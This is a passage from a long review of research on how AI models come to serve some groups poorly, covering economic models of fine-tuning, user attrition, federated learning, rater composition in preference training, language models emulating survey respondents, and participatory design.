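For example, suppose a developer has built a model with performance q0 = 0.25 and takes half of all revenue. Two specialists each have c1 = 1 and a fixed cost of 0.05, but the second one's market brings in a tenth as much revenue at the same performance. The first raises performance to 0.5 and makes a profit of about 0.14. The second would do best by raising it to 0.275, but it would earn only 0.013 before the fixed cost, so it would lose money and abstains.

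The second specialist free-rides if it has no fixed cost but must pay at least 0.1 for each unit of improvement. Its share of the extra revenue is only 0.05 per unit, so it sells the general model without improving it.

### From firms to groups

The game is about firms rather than social groups. In it, a domain with little revenue or high costs may get no adapted product. One could infer that a small or poor group will be left with a general model made for others, though Laufer and colleagues do not show this. The inference is plausible because people with little money bring in little revenue, and a shortage of text or recordings in their language makes adaptation expensive. But a small group can be rich, and a hospital or government may pay for people who cannot.

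The choices of developers who adapt open models fit the inference. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a public library of AI models. Of those that listed any language, more than 75% listed English and 4.4% listed Chinese, the second most common. Fine-tuned versions generally listed fewer languages than the models they came from, and the changes were overwhelmingly towards English. But developers write these labels themselves, and a model may still work in a language its label no longer lists. The count also gives a hobbyist's experiment the same weight as a product with millions of users.

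Public and charitable funding is the main evidence against the inference. *LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects Covering 50+ African Languages* (Whitehead, 2026) reports grants for languages, dialects and sign languages used by more than 500 million people. The World Bank has started a project in Malawi to bring Chichewa into AI models (Whitehead, 2026, *World Bank and Gates Foundation Launch Initiative to Bring Chichewa*). Sixty organisations have committed to helping people use AI in their own languages (Gates Foundation, 2026, *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people*). They include Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation (Pollard, 2026, *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*). Google already funds Project Vaani, which aims to collect more than 150,000 hours of speech across every district of India.

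Communities also adapt models for their own use. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) covers 14 open projects, including Aya, which aimed to cover 101 languages, and a Singaporean project for 13 Southeast Asian languages and dialects. A member of Masakhane, an African research community, recalled that Africans previously had to pay for access to many African datasets. *Soro* (2026) presents two Tajik chatbots that developers in Tajikistan adapted from an open general model. The smaller is meant for rural areas with poor internet access.

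These efforts show that a small or poor group is not always left with a model made for others, though it may still depend on someone who is not seeking a profit. Most of the 2026 announcements are promises rather than measured improvements. Of the world's about 7,000 languages, the African grants cover ones with roughly 10 million users each on average, so even donors may reach the larger groups first.

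The effect of support also depends on what it pays for. In the example above, a grant of 0.04 towards the second specialist's fixed cost would make its product just profitable. But the specialist would still improve performance by only 0.025, because the grant does not change what a further improvement would earn. To get more adaptation, a donor would have to pay for the improvement itself or make it cheaper, for instance by making recordings of the language free to everyone.

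Volunteers also need a model they are allowed to change. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) extends the game by letting the developer choose how open to make the model. If the developer does not release it, the specialist gets nothing.

Governments could instead require firms to meet a minimum standard, but this can backfire. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) replaced performance with safety in one version of the game and added a regulator. Suppose costs are equal and the split stays at one half. Without regulation, the firms would reach a safety level of 0.5. If the regulator requires only the specialist to reach 0.4, the developer can invest nothing, and the specialist will do just enough to reach 0.4. The developer's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.20, the specialist's falls from 0.19 to 0.04, and the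 product is less safe than it would be without regulation. Also requiring the developer to reach 0.25 would restore the safety level to 0.5.

The same could happen with a rule on accuracy for a neglected group. The paper suggests its results may extend to other attributes with a similar structure, but it did not study this kind of accuracy.

### When badly served users leave

Users can also refuse to take part. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* models a service that retrains on its current users' data after each round. For each group,

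next round's users = current users × fraction who stay + new arrivals

The fraction of a group's users who stay falls as the model's error on that group rises. If 100 new people from each of two groups arrive every round, and 90% of one group's users stay but only 70% of the other's, the groups settle at 1,000 and 333 users. The second group then supplies only a quarter of the data, although equal numbers from both groups tried the service. Retraining on this mix makes the model worse for the second group's remaining users.

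How strongly users react to changes in error determines whether a small imbalance grows. In the earlier example with correct outputs of +1 and −1, the balance is unstable when the fraction of users who stay is e^(−error). With 100 arrivals per group, the balanced state has 158 users in each. If chance shifts the groups to 165 and 151, 40.1% of the larger group and 33.6% of the smaller one stay, and the gap widens from 14 users to about 15.5. If users reacted half as strongly, the gap would shrink to about 10, and the groups would return to balance.

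To estimate real reactions, the researchers used their autocomplete trial, in which 1,000 online workers retyped tweets in either African American English or standard American English. Training for the worst-off group raised median satisfaction with the African American English tweets from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of workers who said they would keep using the tool from 70% to 85%. If people behaved as they said, departures would halve and the long-run number of users would double. However, the researchers simulated later rounds from the survey answers rather than observing actual departures, and the workers did not necessarily speak the dialect they were typing.

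Data on chatbot use suggest that poor service keeps people away. In *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025) compared 147 countries and economies. In 2025, 9.9% of working-age people used AI where the main language has little text online, compared with 21.3% elsewhere. Most of this gap reflects other differences, such as income and internet access. After adjusting for these, they estimated that language lowered use by 2.1 percentage points, about a fifth of the current level in those countries. This estimate is very uncertain. The 95% interval runs from 4% to 38% of the current level, and two of their four methods gave intervals that included zero. They also classified each country by one dominant language. The Democratic Republic of Congo counted as well served, presumably because of French, which many people there do not speak at home.

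Other people stay but switch languages. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) analysed 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from 2024. Users in Asia and Africa wrote in English far more often than the number of English speakers would suggest, especially where models handled the local language badly. Because these users appear in the data as writers of English, the developer learns nothing more about their own language. The study left out anyone with fewer than five conversations, so it could not count people who tried the chatbot and gave up.

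The model of departing users also does not apply to people who cannot leave, such as those the police search for in a face-recognition database.

### When sharing is voluntary

Hospitals or companies with their own data can build a model alone or with others. In federated learning, each participant trains a model on its own data, and the participants combine these models without exchanging records. In *Model-sharing Games*, Donahue and Kleinberg (2020) asked which participants would want to join.

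Suppose each hospital wants to estimate the average effect of a treatment on its own patients. A hospital with n patients has an expected squared error of μ/n if it works alone, where μ measures the variation between patients. If several hospitals pool their estimates in proportion to their patient numbers, hospital j's expected error is

μ/N + σ² × [S + (N − n_j)²] / N²

N is the total number of patients, S is the sum of the other hospitals' squared patient numbers, and σ² measures how much the true effect varies between hospitals. The first term shrinks as more patients join. The second is the error added by using an estimate based partly on other hospitals' patients.

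With μ = 10 and σ² = 1, three hospitals with 5 patients each have an error of 2 alone and 1.33 together, so all three want to share. With 25 patients each, the error is 0.4 alone and 0.8 together, so none wants to share. When all hospitals are the same size, sharing reduces error only if each has fewer than μ/σ² patients, which is 10 here.

The outcome is less obvious when sizes differ. In the next example, hospitals A and B have 5 patients each and C has 25.

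| Who shares | Error for A | Error for B | Error for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| A and B | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.40 |
| B and C | 2.00 | 1.72 | 0.39 |
| All three | 1.55 | 1.55 | 0.41 |

C would like one small partner, but A and B do better with each other. An arrangement is stable if no set of hospitals could all gain by regrouping, and here the only stable one is for A and B to share data while C stays alone. Adding C's much larger dataset would make the model worse for the small hospitals, even with their own data included in full, because C's patients would dominate the pooled estimate.

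Personalised models can remove the conflict. Donahue and Kleinberg considered three hospitals with 30 patients each and one with 300. Each small hospital has an error of 0.333 alone, and 0.278 if the three form a pooled estimate and each mixes it with its own. If the large hospital joins under the same rule, the small hospitals' error rises slightly, to 0.280. But if each hospital can choose a separate weight for every other hospital's estimate, their error falls to 0.269 when all four join. The large hospital's error also falls, from 0.0333 to 0.0325. Donahue and Kleinberg proved that with the best weights, every participant does best when everyone joins.

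These figures are averages over many possible hospitals, and the model assumes that no hospital knows how unusual its patients are. If a hospital whose patients respond very differently from everyone else's shared its data, its error would be much higher than the average in the table. A hospital that knew this might not share, and the pooled model would then include no data on patients like its own.

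### Unequal pay for identical workers

A party's fallback can create inequality even when nobody lacks data. *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality* (Kamp and Fish, 2025) models a job market in which all candidates are equally productive. A firm and a candidate meet at random and bargain over how to split a surplus of 1, the value of the candidate's work. A coin toss decides who makes the first offer. If the other side rejects it, either can leave to look for a new match. If neither leaves, they swap roles and try again, with the surplus reduced to a fraction d of its previous size.

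The value of leaving is a fraction τ of what a person or firm can expect from a new match, so it depends on how others in the market behave. *Beliefs, Relationships, and Equality* (Kamp, Nkeng and colleagues), an earlier version of the model, traces the inequality to correct beliefs about who can credibly threaten to leave.

Suppose d = 0.9 and τ = 0.4, and candidates come in two equally common types that differ only in their bargaining strategies. In one stable outcome, candidates of the first type keep 71% of the surplus and those of the second type keep 8%. The general formula for the largest gap between the types is

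(d − τ) / (1 − τ × p)

where p is the first type's share of the candidates. Here it gives 0.5 / 0.8, or about 63 percentage points.

Nobody can gain by acting differently. In this model, an acceptable offer must be worth at least as much as leaving plus 5%, which is half of what one round of delay would destroy. A candidate of the second type expects 8% from any other firm, so leaving is worth only 0.4 × 8%, or about 3%. Adding 5% gives 8%, which is what the firm offers. A candidate of the first type can refuse such an offer because other firms would pay far more. Every firm can therefore offer the second type low pay because the other firms do the same.

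An equal split is also stable in this market, and the model does not predict which outcome will occur. Kamp and Fish therefore used a standard learning algorithm to study how bargainers might learn their strategies in a simpler game with two players and two rounds. In one example, the firm started by offering half to each of two candidates. With offers in steps of 1/16, one candidate could end up with 1/16 of the surplus and the other with 15/16, depending only on the candidates' starting strategies.

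More representative data would not prevent this inequality, because the candidates are equally productive and no model makes errors about them that extra records could correct. Kamp, Nkeng and colleagues similarly point out that fairness rules that equalise error rates have nothing to correct when the groups have identical data. Redistributing the surplus once might not have a lasting effect, because the strategies that produced the gap would remain.

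The model shows that such an outcome is possible, not that it is common. It does not explain why a bargaining strategy would coincide with a social group, although Kamp and Fish suggest that norms discouraging women from negotiating could cause this. If such a gap did arise, accurate data could help preserve it. A salary adviser trained on complete records from this market would correctly predict that candidates of the second type get 8%, and might advise them to ask for no more.

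## Language models: whose feedback trains them and whose answers they give

Developers fine-tune a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers, so a group that supplies no ratings may end up with a chatbot that suits other people. Developers and pollsters also use finished models to guess how people would answer a question, which matters most for people who were never asked.

### From ratings to a chatbot

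A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, which makes it fluent but not reliably helpful. Developers then fine-tune it to imitate good answers that people have written, as *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes. Next, they train a reward model to predict how people rank several answers to the same request, and fine-tune the language model again to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

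If 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the reward scores that best fit their choices differ by ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85. The 30% who preferred B still affect the scores at this stage, because unanimous raters would have produced a much larger difference.

They can lose most of their influence in the last round of fine-tuning. How much they lose depends on the penalty for departing from the model's earlier behaviour. The best balance between score and penalty is

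new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(score / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model was equally likely to give A or B before. With β = 1, it now gives A 70% of the time, in line with the raters. With β = 0.5 the figure is 84%, and with β = 0.1 it is 99.98%, so users get the answer that three raters in ten preferred about twice in 10,000 conversations. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the chatbot straight from the comparisons, but the ideal result follows the same formula.

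Disagreement among raters can also disappear before training starts. According to *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), developers train reward models to predict the majority's label, and they drop or play down items on which raters disagree. If 30% of a large pool of raters prefer B to A and three raters chosen at random vote, B wins only about 22% of the time (0.3³ + 3 × 0.3² × 0.7). With five raters, that falls to about 16%.

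The reward model normally receives the request and the answer but no information about the rater, so it cannot learn that one community wants blunt answers and another dislikes them, however many members of each took part.

### Who the raters were

Early developers used raters they could easily hire. *LaMDA* (2022), on Google's chatbot of that name, acknowledges that people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented among the crowdworkers, who might not fully reflect the chatbot's users. For *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), DeepMind used only UK residents whose first language was English. Of these raters, 81% were white and 3% were 65 or older.

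Some widely used preference datasets come from very few people. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Peking University hired 28 annotators for PKU-SafeRLHF, and that Anthropic hired and trained a small group of contractors for HH-RLHF.

OpenAssistant, a project of the German non-profit LAION, instead invited anyone to help. More than 13,500 volunteers wrote, labelled and ranked messages in 35 languages. The organisers merged conflicting rankings with a version of Tideman's method, a voting rule that gives priority to the strongest majorities. Kilcher and colleagues report that the annotators had a median age of 26 and that 89.1% of them identified as male.

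Those two figures appear to come from a survey on the project's Discord channel, answered by 270 people, about 2% of the volunteers. Active contributors were more likely to see the survey and reply, so the true proportions may differ. A small number of volunteers also produced a large part of the data, which gave them more influence than the rest. The dominant languages were English and Spanish, the latter because prominent people in the Spanish machine-learning community had publicised the project. The open invitation did not produce a balanced group because participation depended on who heard about the project and how much time they had.

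*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) used a more deliberately chosen group of 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers. Participants described their values and what they wanted from AI, then talked to several language models and scored the answers. The conversations focused on controversial and value-laden topics. The dataset links each of the 68,371 scores to the participant's profile, so others can see who disagreed with whom.

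According to *PRISM-X* (2026), which reuses the data, the participants came from 75 countries and included samples of 300 people in Britain and 300 in the United States, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. The other 900 participants add variety but do not represent any particular population. Even a matched sample would include only about six people from a group that makes up 2% of the country.

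*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents a larger dataset, Community Alignment. Ziems and colleagues say that Meta recruited its 15,000 participants in five countries through the polling company YouGov. The dataset covers Italian, French, Portuguese and Hindi as well as English. The median participant completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM, so researchers can learn more about what each person likes. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can also compare their reactions to the same request.

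The Community Alignment study also found that a minority can take part and still have no way to say what it prefers. When a model generates several answers to one request, they tend to be alike. A rater who wants a gentle answer but sees only blunt ones cannot express that preference, just as users of the Moral Machine could not choose equal treatment. When raters instead chose among answers deliberately generated to differ from each other, models learned people's varied preferences better from their choices.

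### Changing only the raters

Comparing chatbots trained on different datasets cannot isolate the effect of the raters, because the datasets also differ in topics, answers and size. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, came closer to a controlled experiment. They generated answers on gender-related topics with a model that had no safety filter, and asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate them. They then fine-tuned models on the ratings of women or men, liberals or conservatives, and white or Black participants, with equal numbers of ratings in each comparison. They repeated this with seven models and used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to score the results.

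Changing who gives the feedback changes the model, though not by much. Models trained on women's ratings were 3.5 percentage points less toxic than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and the difference between models trained on white and Black participants' ratings was similar.

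The experiment does not show that any group liked its chatbot less, because GPT-4o-mini rated every model by one standard of emotional awareness. Black and conservative participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than white and liberal participants had, so they may have understood the term differently or been easier to satisfy. To test whether leaving out a group's judgments makes a model suit that group less, researchers would have to ask new members of the group which of the two versions they preferred.

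People in the same group also disagreed a good deal, so there was no single women's view or conservative view for a model to learn. Across the whole study, ratings differed on about 85% of the answers. Agreement on toxicity within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

How the researchers combined the toxicity ratings affected the models' toxicity scores more than who gave the ratings did. The table shows how much training on the ratings changed those scores.

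| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority vote on each answer | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating for each answer | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating also gives the model more examples than a majority vote does. But averaging worked almost as well, even though it leaves only one rating per answer. The advantage therefore seems to come mostly from keeping some of the disagreement rather than from the extra examples. If two people rate an answer 1 for toxicity and a third rates it 5, the majority vote is 1, while the average is 2.3, which the researchers would round to 2.

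### Groups held out of training

Excluding a group is a stricter test than changing the mix of raters. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, trained language models to predict whether a person would find a post offensive, given the post and the person's demographic profile. In one test they withheld five groups from the training data: people from Oceania, people from Brazil, people aged 50 or over, people who gave their gender as "other", and people at one level of socio-economic status. The table compares results on these groups with results on groups included in training.

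| What the model predicts | Measure | Groups in training | Held-out groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's judgment | Accuracy | 0.546 | 0.556 |
| A group's majority judgment | Accuracy | 0.570 | 0.572 |
| The share of a group that is offended | Squared error | 0.255 | 0.310 |
| The majority judgment of all raters | Accuracy | 0.632 | 0.628 |
| The share of all raters who are offended | Squared error | 0.070 | 0.122 |

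Accuracy hardly changed, and for individuals it was slightly higher in the held-out groups. The model was worse at estimating how many people would be offended. Some of that may be noise in the averages used to score it, because the held-out groups probably had fewer raters per post, and an average over fewer people is less stable.

The similar accuracies are weaker evidence of transfer than they look. Guessing would score 0.5, so the model predicted individuals' judgments poorly in both sets of groups, and its accuracy had little room to fall. The model was a version of Llama, a general model presumably trained on text from Brazil and Oceania before this training. The test also compares different people. Nobody trained a second model with the held-out groups included, so the result does not show how much their judgments would have helped.

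Even so, there is reason to expect the loss to be small. In the three datasets that Wang, Zhang and colleagues used, no single attribute such as age or country explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people judged the same post. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups. In Rolf and colleagues' terms, a group's own data add little when the group-specific part of the error is small. But these figures are averages over many posts, and a model can do well on average and still misjudge particular posts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe one that most raters found inoffensive but that a Japanese rater found offensive, because the topic was historically sensitive in Japan.

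Combinations of rater attributes might be more informative than single ones. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) tested models that predict each rater's judgments of hate speech. A model trained on the text and the majority's labels had an F1 score of 0.415, where F1 accounts for both false alarms and missed cases and has a maximum of 1. A model that also used the rater's full profile scored 0.725. An earlier study of toxic comments had found no benefit from single attributes. On the same comments, the full profile raised the F1 score from 0.486 to 0.645.

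This comparison probably overstates what can be learned from group membership. The better model also trained on individual judgments instead of majority labels, which would have helped by itself. The researchers divided the data by text, so nearly all of the 2,263 raters in the hate-speech test had also supplied training data. A combination of seven attributes may fit only one or two raters, so the model could have learned those people's habits. Researchers would have to test it on new people with similar profiles to find out whether it had learned anything about groups.

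### Emulated voters

Pollsters and social scientists have begun to give language models the profiles of real people and ask how those people would vote. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) did this in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* for respondents to a large American election survey who had reported voting for one of the two main presidential candidates. Each profile gave the person's race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly predicted about 85% of the individual votes in the 2020 election. The table shows how far, in percentage points, its predictions overstated (+) or understated (−) each group's Democratic vote.

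| Voters | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | −8.5 | −9.4 | −10.6 |
| Women | +3.3 | +8.6 | +3.5 |
| At most a high school education | −4.7 | −7.6 | −10.8 |
| Everyone (size of error only) | 2.6 | 0.1 | 3.1 |

In 2016 the errors for men and women cancelled out, so the overall result was almost exactly right. A pollster who checked only the total would have trusted a model that made the gap between men and women about three times too large.

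Claude was exaggerating real differences between groups. When Qi and colleagues gave it only one attribute, such as a voter's gender, it gave the same answer for that group in all 20 repetitions, as if everyone in the group voted alike. Removing gender from the full profiles reduced the largest error for men or women by 42%, and removing education reduced the largest error between education groups by 64%, with no significant loss of accuracy on individuals. But removing race made Claude underestimate Black voters' Democratic share by 18.5 points, when its estimate had been within 1 point before.

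Two remedies failed. Running Claude five times and taking the majority vote made no difference, because it gave the same vote in every run for more than 99% of respondents. Adding an instruction not to under-represent the preferences of the voter's racial or ethnic community increased the largest racial error for 2020 from 12.4 to 25.8 points. That error was for Native Americans, and its exact size is uncertain because there were only 89 of them.

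These tests cover people who answered a survey and voted. One proposed use of emulated voters is to estimate the views of people who do neither, but those people have no reported votes to check the predictions against.

### Population Fidelity

da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, developed a measure that separates different ways of misrepresenting a population. It has three parts, each between 0 and 1:

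- Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between a group's real answers and the model's answers for that group.
- Adaptability compares how much groups differ from each other in the model and in reality. It is 1 if the typical difference is the same size, and 0.5 if it is half or twice as large.
- Structure is the rank correlation between the real and modelled differences for every pair of groups, with negative values counted as 0. It is high when the groups that are most alike in reality are also most alike in the model.

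The overall score is the cube root of the three parts multiplied together, so a model that fails completely on one part scores 0.

Suppose 20% of group A, 30% of group B and 80% of group C say they are happy. One model gives the average, 43%, for every group. Its accuracy is 0.76, but its adaptability is 0. A second model gives 80% for A, 20% for B and 30% for C. These figures have the right average and the right amount of variation, so its adaptability is 1, but it assigns them to the wrong groups, so its accuracy is 0.60 and its structure is 0. Accuracy alone would rank the first model higher, even though it ignores group differences.

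Real models have much the same weakness. The researchers compared models' answers with the World Values Survey on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in other people, for more than 600 combinations of country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. Across 164 tests, median accuracy was 0.83 and median structure was 0.06. Giving every group the survey's average answer would have matched or beaten the models' accuracy in 157 of the tests. The models were therefore accurate mostly because their answers were close to the average, and they had learned very little about which groups differ. da Silva and colleagues cite similar findings from earlier work by Santurkar and co-authors, who in 2023 found a bias towards dominant viewpoints, and Boelaert and co-authors, who in 2025 found that the groups a model favours change arbitrarily with the model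 and the topic.

Developers sometimes try to correct a cultural bias by fine-tuning a model on a country's survey answers. da Silva and colleagues tested six models on survey questions before and after fine-tuning them on German or Mexican answers to other questions in the same survey. Fine-tuning on Mexican answers moved the models' average 0.038 closer to the Mexican average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the overall fidelity score for groups within Mexico fell slightly, by 0.010. Median adaptability within Mexico also fell, from 0.62 to 0.42, and fine-tuning on German answers reduced median adaptability within Germany from 0.75 to 0.50.

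This result is plausible because the training answers came from each country's combined responses. A model that learns one Mexican answer to each question is not trained to distinguish a young worker's answer from a retired widow's. The study used fairly small models, English prompts and only two countries, so other kinds of fine-tuning may work better. But it shows that a developer could add a country's data and see the average improve without representing the groups within that country any better.

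### Can simulated people stand in for missing ones?

Recruiting enough members of a small group is slow and expensive, so developers may want to ask a model what the group would say instead. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) make the most careful case for this in *From Fallback to Frontline*. They asked language models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic, then compared the estimates with the judgments of at least 50 members of the relevant group. A single model estimate of women's views was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's judgments.

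One person's answer is a poor estimate of a group's opinion. Suppose 30% of women find a comment toxic. If researchers estimate that share from one randomly chosen woman's answer (1 for yes, 0 for no), the expected squared error is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Averaging the answers of k women reduces it to 0.21 / k. A model whose estimate is off by 20 percentage points has a squared error of 0.04, about the same as the average of five women's answers. Asking 50 women reduces the error to 0.004, but asking the model 50 times leaves it at about 0.04.

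The models also predicted a group's reactions better than people did, especially people from outside the group. Women were particularly poor at predicting what men would find toxic. A developer who cannot reach members of a large, well-documented group may therefore get a better estimate from a model than from a few outsiders.

Models probably estimate the answers of smaller groups less accurately, though the raw figures exaggerate the difference. On a second dataset, of judgments about the safety of chatbot conversations, the model's error rose steadily as Amin and colleagues added attributes to the description of a group, and it was generally higher for less common racial groups. Part of this increase could again be noise, because the correct answer for a narrow group is based on fewer people. Qi and colleagues checked for such an effect among their emulated voters by dividing racial groups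 by gender and shuffling the gender labels 1,000 times. For 2012 and 2016, but not 2020, Claude's largest error was greater than the shuffled data could explain.

Most of the models were also worse than people at identifying which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. Developers need to identify these comments to know where leaving out non-binary raters would matter.

Fine-tuning can make a language model's inaccurate estimates look reliable. Amin and colleagues compared versions of the same models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots. After that training, the models' estimates of how a group would react varied about ten times less but were generally farther from the truth, so a user who saw the same number each time might wrongly trust it. Letting models reason at length before answering did not reliably improve the estimates, because the models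 tended to apply their own definition of toxicity instead of estimating the group's reaction.

Developers have to ask some members of a group to find out how closely a model's answers match the group's views. Simulation is therefore most useful for filling gaps in data about groups that developers have already sampled, and least trustworthy for groups they have never asked. An unchecked simulation can be badly wrong. For example, models answering Moral Machine dilemmas with assigned personas produced a political divide that was not found in people's own answers. Amin and colleagues accept that in some high-stakes decisions people should speak for themselves, even where a model's estimate would be more accurate.

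### Answers without a preference behind them

All of these methods assume that a person's rating records a real preference. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this is often untrue. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that when researchers asked people the same political questions months apart, the answers on some issues were only weakly related. Many respondents seemed to be answering without having an opinion, and survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Other people form a view only when asked, and the wording or order of the questions affects what they say.

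Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this in preference data by finding cases where one person had rated nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of 683 such pairs. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a request is, the ratings differed by that much in 36% of 673 pairs, though some of the 673 had real differences in meaning. One PRISM participant rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. A PluriHarms participant gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request in different words.

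The researchers also classified 44 cases in which a PRISM participant had given clearly different scores to identical exchanges, and attributed 57% of them to non-attitudes. This percentage does not apply to all ratings, because the researchers selected only inconsistent cases. Participants scored several answers to the same message, so some inconsistencies may reflect comparisons between answers rather than non-attitudes. For example, a plain greeting might get a low score beside a warmer one and a high score beside a rude one.

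If unstable answers were random, they would weaken a majority without reversing it. Suppose 60% of raters have a settled view of a request, and 60% of those consider it harmful. If the remaining 40% of raters answer at random, 56% of all answers will be "harmful" (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5). But if the unsettled raters lean towards leniency and answer "harmful" only 30% of the time, the total falls to 48%, and most answers are now "not harmful". Recruiting more raters in the same way would not correct this.

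PluriHarms provides some evidence of such a lean. The less consistent half of its raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. But the consistent raters may not be better judges. Someone who scores nearly every request close to 100 will look consistent because the scores have no room to vary. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is unknown whether removing inconsistent raters improves the models trained on their data.

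The objection does not make it harmless to leave people out. Demographic and psychological characteristics explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so there is no reason to think that a missing group's answers would be less meaningful than anyone else's. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another. They are mainly concerned with contested questions about values, on which groups are also most likely to disagree.

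Some disagreement between raters may be noise, which complicates the case for preserving it. Ali and colleagues took the success of training on every rating as evidence that dissent carries information. But averaging the ratings worked almost as well, and averaging also cancels out random mistakes, so much of the dissent could still be noise. Similarly, the large differences within groups that Wang, Zhang and colleagues found could be lasting differences between people, or answers that the same people would change a week later.

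Asking raters to judge a few of the same items again would help tell these apart, and would cost much less than a full second round of ratings. It would not detect raters who interpret a question differently from each other but each stick to their own interpretation. If one group understands "helpful" as informative and another as comforting, both will rate consistently, and their ratings will look like a conflict of values even though they are in effect answering different questions.

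## Studies of participation in design

A group can supply plenty of data or ratings and still have no say in what developers build. Its members might also take part in design, as engineers or as people the engineers consult. Researchers have tested the effect of such participation far less often than the effect of data.

### Choices that designers make

Before training a model, someone decides what it should predict, what information about each person it will use, which groups to test it on and which mistakes to tolerate. *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* (Fazelpour and De-Arteaga, 2021) argues that a diverse team is especially valuable at this stage, because how well people foresee a system's effects on others probably depends on their own identity and social role.

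One healthcare algorithm used patients' past costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. Black patients had less access to care and so cost less, and the algorithm systematically underestimated their needs. If two patients are equally ill, but one lives far from a clinic and costs $4,000 a year while the other costs $8,000, a model that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the second patient as needier. More records from patients like the first would not help, because the model already predicts their costs correctly. Someone who knew that people in the first patient's community go without care might have objected to using cost as the target.

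Other design choices can hide a group in similar ways. The Spanish hearing-loss study had no category for homemakers, and companies' overall accuracy figures concealed their systems' errors on darker-skinned women until auditors measured that group separately. Designers also decide what happens after a prediction. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga describe how a model that predicts loan defaults can be used to offer academic support to students at risk or to shame borrowers publicly on their social networks.

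A mixed team could make better choices because its members may know different things, such as which patients avoid hospitals. They may also discuss a problem more thoroughly, sharing more information and feeling less pressure to agree, but only if they work together and feel able to speak.

### An experiment with 400 engineers

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) reports the main experiment on who builds a model. The researchers asked about 400 engineers to predict people's maths test scores from biographical details like those in a job application. About 80% were students in a university machine learning bootcamp, who did the task as graded homework. The rest were freelancers with nearly four years' experience on average.

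The data came from an international survey of adult skills run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The researchers randomly assigned each engineer to one of four conditions:

| Training data | Extra help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biased sample | None | Baseline for comparison |
| Representative sample | None | Less biased predictions |
| Biased sample | Reminder that algorithms can be biased | More accurate predictions, but mainly because they varied less |
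| Biased sample | Reminder and a plain-language technical guide | Less bias if engineers understood the guide, but most did not follow it |

According to Cowgill and Dell'Acqua's (2019) preregistered plan, the biased sample selected against women and contained people who fitted stereotypes about who is good at maths. Adding more women chosen in the same way would therefore have reduced the shortage of women but left the stereotype in place.

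Within each condition, the researchers also varied the incentives at random. Students had to reach a lower or higher accuracy to pass, and earned less or more extra credit for doing well. Freelancers competed for prizes. Every engineer's model then made predictions for 20,000 new people from a representative sample, whose real scores the researchers knew. To test directly for discrimination, they also gave the models pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender.

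Cowgill and colleagues found that biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers' behaviour. Those with representative data spent more hours on the task and responded more strongly to the incentives, probably because each extra hour improved their models more. Poor data can therefore harm a group both by teaching the model the wrong pattern and by giving engineers less reason to improve it.

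The technical guide described ways to correct for a biased sample. Engineers who understood it reduced bias, but most did not follow its advice, and their models were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder.

### What the engineers' own backgrounds explained

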